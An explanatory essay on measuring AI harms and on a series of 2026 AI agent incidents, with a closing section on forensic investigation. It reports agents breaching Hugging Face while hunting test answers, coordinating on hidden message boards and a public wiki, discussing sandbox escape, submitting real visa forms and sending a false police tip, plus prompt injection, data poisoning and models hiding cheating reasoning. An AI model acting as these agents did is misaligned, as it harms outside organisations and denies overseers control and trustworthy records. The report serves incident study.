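Here N is the number of people exposed, p is the rate at which the harm happens without the new cause, and δ is the relative excess. Np is then the expected number of cases without the new cause, and δNp is the number of extra cases. When cases are rare and independent, their total varies by chance by about √(Np) from year to year. Dividing δNp by √(Np) gives z = δ√(Np). Scientists often consider a z of 2 worth investigating, and many want 3 or more before they are confident.

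Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 14 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it, which is close to the American rate. Suppose also that the chatbot raises that risk by 2%.

- Expected deaths: 100,000,000 × 14/100,000 = 14,000
- Extra deaths: 2% of 14,000 = 280
- Random variation: √14,000 ≈ 118
- z ≈ 280/118 ≈ 2.4

Researchers could detect this excess if they knew exactly how many deaths to expect, because one that large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 year in 100. But they can't predict the number that precisely. Suicides in the United States fell by about 3% in 2020 and rose by almost 5% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An ordinary 3% swing among these 100 million people is 420 deaths, enough to hide the 280 caused by the chatbot. Counting that swing as background variation lowers z to about 0.6.

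More users would not solve this problem, because only random variation shrinks in relative terms as a population grows. A 3% change in the underlying rate is still 3% among a billion people.

Signature harm can be detected from far fewer cases. Suppose a hospital expects one case of a rare malformation every two years, or 0.5 a year, and sees six in one year. The probability of seeing six or more by chance is about 1 in 70,000. But if 1,000 hospitals each tracked 100 rare conditions, one or two such clusters would probably appear every year by chance. A doctor who finds one still needs to ask, as Lenz did, what the patients have in common.

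### Chatbots and self-harm

Case reports about chatbots and suicide are accumulating. The AI Incident Database's May-to-July batch includes 11 incidents involving chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal dangers, many of them from earlier years. A later entry on the database's *Large language model developers* page concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon whose parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene.

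In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It reported about 800 million weekly users that month, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people a week.

This does not show that ChatGPT made any of them worse. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some would have confided in a chatbot shortly before. If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by 2%, about 1,400 more or fewer people would die each year. A few dozen lawsuits are compatible with either an increase or a decrease. Chatbots may help some people who would not talk to anyone else, and those people do not sue or appear in incident databases.

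Lawsuits can still provide good evidence about individual deaths. A Vioxx patient's heart attack showed no trace of the drug, but a chatbot conversation leaves a transcript. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They rely on months of his conversations with ChatGPT, which they say encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The transcripts can establish what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether Adam would have lived if he had never used it.

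In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, among other things. Its terms prohibited users from asking for help to harm themselves and required minors to have a parent's consent. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

The misuse defense combines two questions, whether the chatbot contributed to Adam's death and whether OpenAI should have prepared for this kind of use. Breaking the terms of use has no bearing on the first. On the second, OpenAI's figures now make it hard to call conversations about suicide unforeseeable, though it published them six months after he died. The repeated referrals to outside help are better evidence for the company, because they suggest that a safeguard worked at least some of the time.

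Another case shows that people can classify the same kind of event differently. In 2024 a 14-year-old American boy, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Jiao and colleagues coded the main failure as overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, whereas a company could call similar behavior misuse. They add that a long relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule. Setzer's mother sued Character.AI and Google, and a trial might have tested these explanations, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

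Experiments can measure less severe effects. In 2025 Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. People who chose to spend more time with it tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The experimenters did not control how long people chatted, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. A trial of this size also could not show an effect on deaths, because at the American rate the expected number of suicides among 981 people in four weeks is about 0.01.

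### Young workers' jobs

The evidence on employment has almost the opposite weakness. Nobody doubts that the statistics show a gap, but researchers can rarely name a particular person who would have had a job without AI.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers and sorted occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, while employment of older workers in those occupations held steady or grew. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

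Random variation can't plausibly explain a gap this large in so many records. But the rise of AI coincided with other changes. Interest rates climbed sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work had become normal.

Remote work is a serious rival explanation because it could hurt beginners in particular. New employees learn much of their job from colleagues sitting nearby. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a large company and found that those who sat near their teammates received more comments on their code, and that junior engineers benefited most. The advantage disappeared when the offices closed in 2020. A company that can no longer train beginners cheaply may hire experienced people instead, whether or not it uses AI.

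The two explanations are hard to separate because most work that a language model can do happens on a computer, so people can also do it at home. Suppose that 80% of the most exposed jobs can be remote but only 20% of the least exposed. If remote work reduced the hiring of young people enough to lower their employment in remote jobs by 10%, it would produce a 6-point gap between the two groups (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) without any effect from AI. To produce a 19-point gap alone, it would have to lower their employment in those jobs by about 32%. With these invented figures, remote work could plausibly explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

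Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation in 2025 by looking separately at AI-exposed occupations that are hard to do from home. Young workers had lost ground there too, which is evidence against remote work as the whole explanation. The decline was also concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks, not to assist with them. But openings for software developers began falling in the first half of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have caused the start of that decline, though it may have prolonged it.

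The comparison would be stronger if the exposure measure recorded what employers do. An occupation counts as "exposed" if AI could perform many of its tasks, whether a company has bought AI tools for everyone or banned them. If AI caused the fall in young people's employment, the fall should be larger at companies that bought the tools. If remote work caused it, employment should recover at companies that have brought their staff back to the office, even if they use a lot of AI.

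A government that wrongly blames AI for job losses might tax automation or retrain young programmers when subsidizing office apprenticeships would help more. Companies have a reason to encourage this mistake, because telling investors that AI has made workers unnecessary sounds better than admitting that sales are falling. A database that records such announcements as incidents will count layoffs caused by falling sales as harm from AI.

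### What would improve detection

After thalidomide, governments set up systems for doctors to report suspected side effects, including Britain's Yellow Card scheme in 1964. After Vioxx, the US Congress told the FDA to build what became Sentinel, a system that lets the agency search insurance and medical records covering many millions of patients to compare people who took a drug with people who did not. AI incident databases resemble the Yellow Card scheme. AI has no close equivalent of Sentinel, and mandatory reports from developers would mostly add more individual cases.

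Knowing who was exposed, and how much, would make the extra deaths much easier to detect. If all 280 extra deaths in the earlier example occurred among the chatbot's 1 million heaviest users, researchers who could identify that group would find 420 suicides instead of the roughly 140 expected in an ordinary year. The value of z would rise from 2.4 to about 24, which ordinary yearly variation could not explain. Only the developer knows who those users are, and linking their accounts to death records would require strict privacy protection.

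A comparison group controls for the yearly swings, because a bad year affects users and non-users alike, but it also adds random variation. With 100 million users and 100 million otherwise similar non-users, the excess of 280 deaths a year would give a z-score of about 1.7 after one year and 2.9 after three.

Finding groups that are "otherwise similar" is difficult. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives a formula for how strong a hidden difference between two groups would have to be to explain away an apparent effect. If exposed people face RR times the risk of others, the required strength is RR + √(RR(RR − 1)), or about 1.16 for a 2% excess (RR = 1.02). A hidden trait could account for that whole excess only if it was at least 16% more common among users and raised the risk of death by at least 16%. Loneliness could easily meet both conditions. Few traits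 could explain a doubling of risk, because the trait would have to be about 3.4 times as common among users and raise the risk 3.4 times.

Random assignment avoids the problem, and developers already use it to test new features. A company could give a new safeguard to 40 million randomly chosen users and compare them with 40 million others. Deaths would be too rare to show a small effect quickly, but warning signs are much more common. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent in a week, each group would have about 60,000 of them. A 2% difference would be 1,200 people, which gives a z-score of about 3.4. Researchers would still need to check that fewer warning signs meant fewer people in danger, since a safeguard might only lead users to hide their intentions.

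Outsiders need access to such data because a company that finds its product harmful has reasons not to publish its findings. *Quantifying Automation Risk* argues that audit records from the organizations using AI are the most direct source for calculating failure rates, especially if they also log near misses. Those records would not cover every system. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that developers often can't observe what happens to models that anyone can download and run. They want reporting to include the other companies in the supply chain and to be less of a burden on those who take part.

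Existing incident databases would also be more useful if their counts were combined with estimates of how many people use each kind of system, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes. The paper's demonstration model corrects for the delay between an event and its first report, and uses Google search trends to separate a surge of public interest from a rise in risk. These adjustments could make a count of reported chatbot harms more meaningful, but they cannot count deaths that nobody connected with a chatbot.

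## The AI agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers leaves much clearer traces than a chatbot that slightly raises the number of suicides. The company has logs from its machines, and the developer usually has transcripts. Even so, linking the agent incidents of 2026 to the companies that ran the agents took between nine days and about five months. In some cases, people noticed something odd long before anyone explained it.

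### Warning signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They were apparently looking for the test's answers. In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI traced the first signs of trouble to May.

On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note on one of OpenAI's internal services, asking other agents for a file it could not find. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unintended message board. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to.

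On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI's responders therefore quickly attributed the scanning to AI agents and knew which test the agents belonged to. The response broke down at the next step, because the staff on call did not treat the scanning as a sign of wider danger.

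Late on July 4, heavy activity by the agents knocked the internal service offline. The next day, responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI handled this as a security problem. It took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, and reported the flaw to the software's vendor. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents had internet access again by July 8.

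Fixing the flaw was sensible, but it did not address the agents' tendency to look for another one. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Responders had seen the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May, but the leaders who needed this information did not have it.

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was harsher and described several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

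OpenAI already had software that monitored many agents' written reasoning, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI says in its summary that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the software on an incident it had already studied, after using hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and the run continued after the alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach.

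### Whom Hugging Face suspected

The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and were inside the company's production systems from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face's own reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions from the early hours of July 9 to the afternoon of July 13, according to the company's account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

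It is less clear when Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion. On Thursday, July 16, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th or later. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on the 13th, Hugging Face detected it on Saturday the 11th. The improvements Hugging Face listed include a system that contacts a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which may mean that an alert went unanswered over the weekend.

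In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the statement it published on July 16, the company described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It named no suspect and said it did not know which model the attacker had used. It considered two possibilities:

- a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules;
- a freely downloadable model without any such restrictions.

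Both possibilities imply a hostile outsider, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. In fact, a leading developer had lost control of its own test, a third possibility that Hugging Face had not mentioned.

News reports soon blurred what Hugging Face had said. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) reported that the company suspected an AI agent "acting on its own". Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reported that it had blamed "an outside agentic product". Hugging Face's original statement used "autonomous" to describe how the attack ran and did not identify who had started it. The description would have applied equally well to an attack by a criminal gang or a foreign government using a capable agent.

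Within days, Hugging Face knew that AI had carried out the attack but did not know who was responsible for it. Officials who had to respond between July 16 and July 20 would have faced the same uncertainty as the players in RAND's exercises, though with far less at stake.

### How the two companies made the connection

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

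Two days later OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on its research network. This activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and at first nobody connected the two. While investigating it, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside company. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace those credentials.

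Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI computer and the same outside storage account. Until then, each company had known only part of what happened. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI probably identified its own agents partly by luck, because the alert that led to them came from later activity on a different network. If the agents had stopped when they left Hugging Face's systems on July 13, OpenAI might have had no alert to investigate, and Hugging Face might still have been looking for a criminal in August.

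OpenAI's chronology suggests that it was unaware of its agents' role for nearly all of the ten days and told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. The headline in Tom's Hardware could give the impression that OpenAI withheld the news for that whole time. Fortune (2026) similarly wrote in August that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Most of the evidence for this account comes from OpenAI, although the security company CrowdStrike helped it validate key findings. Two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated how the agents had behaved, but METR (2026) notes that checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the scope of that work.

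Even the number of models involved was briefly uncertain. In July a person familiar with the matter told Business Standard that there were three. OpenAI names two, its released model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model that did most of the damage.

Once the developer was known, people disagreed about what had caused the attack. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that calling the agents rogue deflected some of the blame from OpenAI, because it was "a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said in the same article that the AI did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Both can be right, since people at OpenAI chose to test the models with fewer safeguards, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Record quoted Hugging Face's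 chief executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing that there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

### DseWiki

Another group of OpenAI's agents had been writing on other people's websites since May, and the public heard nothing about it until September. Their main gathering place was DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers that anyone could edit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, gives this sequence:

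- On May 11 agents first tried out a wiki.
- On May 24 they first succeeded in writing to DseWiki.
- From June 16 to 22 their activity peaked, and they fought an "edit war" with the site's administrator, who was deleting their messages.
- On June 21 and 22 visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses appeared on the site.
- On June 22 the activity died out.
- On September 4 outside researchers published their findings.

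The agents had a harmless task, which was to look up information on the web within a time limit, and they used the wiki to swap answers and tips. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* cites a Reuters count of more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 different names. The agents made up these names themselves, so the number of names is not a reliable measure of the number of agents.

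Some of those names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested where the agents came from. The administrator and any other visitor could see that name in June, but it proved very little because anyone can type "OpenAI" into a wiki. People who run old websites also routinely delete junk from automated programs. The administrator noticed the problem within weeks and could remove pages, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

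Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, was among the researchers who eventually recognized the pattern. According to Engadget, they uncovered the hijacking in August using only what the agents had written on the wiki. They did not have the agents' transcripts, which they said would probably reveal much more about motives and strategy. They published their data, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, turned it into a public, searchable database.

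OpenAI confirmed the researchers' central claim on September 5, a day after they published it. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* reports that the company acknowledged the "wiki incident" in a statement and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior.

### When OpenAI learned about the wiki

OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had found out about the incident. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. LBC likewise reports that officials learned of the incident "weeks ago", while executives were dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face. That would place the discovery after the middle of July.

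Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI knew roughly a month earlier, before the Hugging Face attack. His main evidence is the visits from OpenAI's addresses on June 21 and 22, just before the agents went silent.

The timing suggests that somebody at OpenAI may have looked at the wiki and then shut down the agents. But the training run might also have ended on schedule, or the visits might have come from the agents themselves. The agents are a less likely source, because they had been active for four weeks by then and OpenAI's addresses appear in the timeline only at the end. An internet address identifies a company's network, not a person, so the visits are better evidence that somebody at OpenAI saw the wiki than that any executive heard about it.

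Both dates may be right. An engineer could have found the wiki in June, stopped the run and told few people, and senior officials could have learned about it in August. Similarly, one team saw the internal message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand it. In that case, OpenAI's attribution lag was four weeks if the engineer was in a position to act, and closer to three months if only the officials were.

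OpenAI's August 26 report on Hugging Face did not mention the wiki, although on either date some people at the company already knew about DseWiki. Even the later date, "weeks" before September 4, means August 21 at the latest. The European Commission could narrow the range further by disclosing when it received OpenAI's report about the wiki. Nolan writes that the Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received the report, but would not say when.

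Von Arx has said she doubts the Hugging Face hack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Her claim is hard to judge. OpenAI's responders already knew on June 27 that agents were using a message board and scanning the network, and they let the test continue, though public criticism might have made them more cautious. Earlier disclosure would more likely have helped Hugging Face by giving it an obvious company to call on July 16.

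### More websites and more companies

Within hours, the DseWiki report prompted Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, to start looking for other affected sites, and volunteers kept finding new ones, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By September 9, Fortune (2026) was reporting 12 more websites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had posted messages or taken other unauthorized actions.

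The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) describes its findings of October 5. The foundation believes that OpenAI's agents made unapproved edits, almost all in test areas that ordinary readers do not see. It also believes they sent millions of automated requests, which "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one of its services in May. It found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate, and it complained that the activity was hard to investigate and attribute.

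The outage shows how an AI failure can look like an ordinary one. Wikimedia's sites receive enormous amounts of automated traffic, and in 2025 the foundation reported that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024. Engineers who saw a service struggling under heavy traffic in May had little reason to suspect a developer's runaway agents. The foundation still says only that the agents may have contributed to the outage.

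OpenAI has also been searching its own records. It says it is reviewing 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and that Australia found out from an email. OpenAI later notified the state of New South Wales about another site, the sixth Australian government website on the list.

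On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In October, it disclosed several more unintended actions by its models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them.

In the first incident, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

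In the second incident, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months. A false tip can waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion, and both harms grow while nobody knows the tip is false.

### The lags compared

The table orders the incidents roughly by the time from the event to its publication. A dash means the accounts above don't include that date or finder.

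| Event | First noticed | Traced to AI | Traced to developer | Made public | Found by | Lag until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 11–13 | July 11–13 | By July 16 | July 20 | July 16 (attack), July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days (attack), 10 days (OpenAI's role) |
| False police tip, July | Late September | Late September | Late September | October | Anthropic | 2–3 months |
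| DseWiki, from May 24 | By mid-June | August, perhaps June inside OpenAI | August, perhaps June inside OpenAI | September 4 | Outside researchers | 103 days |
| Three organizations breached, from April | – | By July 30 | By July 30 | July 30 | – | 3–4 months |
| Medicare portal, June | – | – | – | By October 6 | – | Up to 4 months |
| Visa applications, May and August | – | By October | By October | October | Anthropic | 4–5 months for the first |
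| Wikimedia edits and traffic, May | May (as an outage) | By October 5 | By October 5 (believed, not confirmed) | October 5 | Wikimedia Foundation | 4–5 months |

The Hugging Face incident is the only case with a lag of less than about two months. OpenAI identified its agents on July 20, nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems. The lag is 69 days if measured from the first note on the internal message board, which is the better start date for judging OpenAI. The date of entry is better for judging how quickly a victim can get an answer.

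Hugging Face had the advantage of security staff, detailed logs and lost credentials that both companies could recognize. The attack was also as distinctive as a signature harm, and nobody could mistake it for normal use. By contrast, Wikimedia's traffic and DseWiki's junk pages looked like everyday website problems. An official who received an incomplete visa application would probably have assumed a person had given up halfway through.

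The delay also depended on who could notice first. When an agent does obvious damage, the victim notices quickly but may be unable to tell whose agent it was. Hugging Face took days to detect the intrusion and then had to wait for OpenAI. If the agent's actions look ordinary, the victim may never notice, so detection depends on the developer checking its records. Anthropic took about two months to discover the police tip, though it did not have to investigate whose model had sent it.

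These delays call for different remedies. Hugging Face would have gained most from a way to ask every large developer whether its agents had been active on certain dates. The Philadelphia police needed Anthropic to review its transcripts sooner. OpenAI's 50 petabytes suggest that the evidence for many incidents sat in storage for months, and that the company began to read it closely only after outsiders had shown there was something to find.

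Publicity helped some organizations find agents sooner. Wikimedia searched for agents because other sites had found them. If the DseWiki report prompted that search, the foundation took at most 31 days to find activity that it had failed to recognize for more than three months. One company's disclosure can therefore help organizations it has never heard of detect their own incidents sooner.

Seven cases are too few to tell which of these factors mattered most. The attack on Hugging Face was the most damaging, the most distinctive and among the best recorded. The victim was also an AI company that knew what agents could do. Any one of these differences might explain the short lag.

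### Incidents missing from the table

Like the table of historical cases, this one leaves out incidents that nobody has found, so its lags look too short. As an invented example, suppose ten agent incidents happen every month from May to October, and half come to light after one month and half after five. By the end of October, the public would know about 25 incidents with one-month lags, from May to September, but only 5 with five-month lags, all from May. Five-sixths of the known incidents would have short lags, although the true share is half. The other 30 incidents would still be unknown.

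The search was also more likely to find OpenAI's agents than those of other developers. Wikimedia says it focused on agents operated by OpenAI, and the volunteers were following a trail that began with agents that used OpenAI's name. If another developer's agents had left unsigned notes on an obscure site, they would have been much harder to find. OpenAI's large share of the known incidents may reflect worse behavior by its agents, heavier use of agents in training, or closer attention from outsiders.

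When the agents' messages were discovered on a public wiki, researchers could also read what the agents had written months earlier, because the wiki, unlike most websites, kept a public history of every change. If the same agents had left their messages in a company's private database, only that company could have found them.

Nearly all of these agents were in training or under test, which affects the lags in both directions. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for its cybersecurity tests, and it reports that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The company made this measurement itself, after the incident and on a single kind of task, but the result gives some reason to expect fewer such attacks from commercial products.

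But the attacks that did occur might be harder to trace. In a test, one company chooses the task, runs the agent and keeps the transcript. When a customer runs the agent, the customer chooses the task and may hold part of the record. The developer may be unable to read it for privacy reasons. The customer and developer can each plausibly blame the other, as Amazon and the Financial Times' sources did over the 13-hour outage.

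## Forensic investigation of AI incidents

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over Amazon's 13-hour outage without the coding agent's records. Forensic investigators reconstruct events from evidence that can withstand a challenge in court or before a regulator. They have long-established methods for computer disks and phones, but for AI agents they have several proposed frameworks and one large outside investigation, of the July attack on Hugging Face.

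### Causes and the records that reveal them

An agent's failure usually has more than one cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from the way accident investigators study human error and sort the causes into three groups:

- System causes are in place before anyone gives the agent a task. They include flaws in the training data, in the training methods, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and in the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
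- Contextual causes come from the task and its surroundings. A request may be vague, a tool may give the agent more power than it needs, or a web page may contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent, a trick known as prompt injection.
- Cognitive causes are flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook information, misunderstand it, make a poor decision or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use the word "cognitive" for convenience and do not claim that agents think as people do.

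In 2024 a researcher asked an AI agent to connect to another computer on his network and then walked away. The agent connected, then changed the computer's software and left it unusable. The agent had more access than the task required, which is a contextual cause, and it did not stop when the task was finished, which is a cognitive one. Its training may also have rewarded that kind of persistence, but only the developer would have the records needed to check.

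Each group of causes calls for different records:

| Cause | Records an investigator needs |
|---|---|
| System | Documents on training data and methods, a log of changes to each version, the system prompt, logs from the scaffolding |
| Contextual | The user's requests, the web pages and emails the agent read, and its tools' versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive | The agent's written reasoning, responses and actions |

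A model's written reasoning can help with all three, but Ezell and colleagues note that it does not always match the process that produced the answer. They also cite research in which penalizing models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it.

In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognized that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. Marking more clearly who wrote what might solve the first problem but not the second. An investigator would need the agent's logs and reasoning to determine which had happened, and a record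 of what Microsoft changed to judge the fix.

Investigators may not be able to determine the cause of an AI incident even with complete records. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made one of its models excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the documentation, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

The records may also be gone by the time anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a rule violation. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. Of the seven agent incidents of 2026 compared earlier, only the attack on Hugging Face became public within 30 days. But most of those agents were in training or under test, where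 developers set their own retention periods. If a customer's agent had sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the developer could have deleted the transcript after 30 days, before anyone looked for it.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store full logs for an initial period and keep them longer when an agent handles money, uses someone's accounts or reads about weapons. This would preserve more evidence but also create a store of private conversations that hackers could steal. Legal duties to keep such data are still limited.

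### What investigators can conclude with different access

The records in the table belong to different companies, and few investigators can see them all. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) therefore organizes investigations by what the investigator can access. Full ("white-box") access includes the model itself and its training data. Partial ("grey-box") access covers the logs, instructions and tools of a deployed system but not the inside of the model. Outside-only ("black-box") access covers only the system's inputs and outputs.

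In one hypothetical case, a financial advice firm uses another company's AI agent to talk to clients and carry out transactions. Over several weeks, the agent starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorized transaction. Three parties investigate the possible causes. Someone may have slipped bad examples into the training data, altered a document the agent consults, or sent it hidden instructions. An update to the model or weak checks on transactions could also be responsible.

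The provider that built the model has full access. It preserves a copy of the model and its training data, then looks for training examples that could have taught the agent to recommend the product. It finds poisoned examples and reports with high confidence that they were the cause.

The advice firm has partial access. It holds the agent's instructions, the clients' conversations, the documents the agent consulted and the record of each transaction check. One document looks suspicious, but it does not reproduce the behavior on its own, and the transaction checks ran as the firm had set them up. The firm can weaken two explanations with this evidence, but its confidence is medium because it cannot look inside the model to confirm a third.

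The regulator starts with only the harmful advice and whatever the firm hands over. When it tries to test the model, it finds that the provider has already updated it. The regulator then builds a substitute that imitates the original model and shows that the bad advice followed a pattern. Its confidence is low because it can't tell whether the cause was the model or the inputs people gave it.

The provider's high rating looks generous. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for linking behavior to training data are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce. The provider would also be investigating its own possible negligence. In the example, it finds the fault and admits it, but if it had reported finding nothing, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked that claim.

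A possible technical remedy for the regulator's difficulty with the updated model is "model version attestation", which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for. This is a verifiable, dated record that ties a piece of behavior to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. Nobody has yet turned it into a working standard. Even with such a standard, an investigator should consider that there may have been no attack, because a model working as its developer built it can still give harmful advice.

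Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank the evidence by how fast it disappears. The working memory of the chips that run the model goes first, sometimes before the next request. The full text the model was processing and the messages it exchanged with tools disappear almost as quickly, unless somebody was already recording them. The host computer's memory is next. Logs last longer if anyone keeps them, the documents an agent consults change as people edit them, and records of the agent's actions survive if the operator set the system up to save them. The model itself and its training data last longest.

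The provider therefore usually holds the most durable evidence, while the victim has access mainly to evidence that is soon lost. A victim who becomes suspicious after a month will have to ask the provider for almost everything.

### Three people, six days

The attack on Hugging Face raised these problems in practice. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth.

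The team worked mainly from a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This was more than partial access usually provides, but not full access. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had locked away after the attack, so the team could not rerun it to see whether it would behave the same way.

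The team's findings depended on which transcripts OpenAI supplied. On the first two visits the team had only about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 that mentioned the message board. The team learned only then that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a project stage, was part of the name of an agent that was assigning work to hundreds of others. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the published account would probably have misdescribed how the agents organized themselves.

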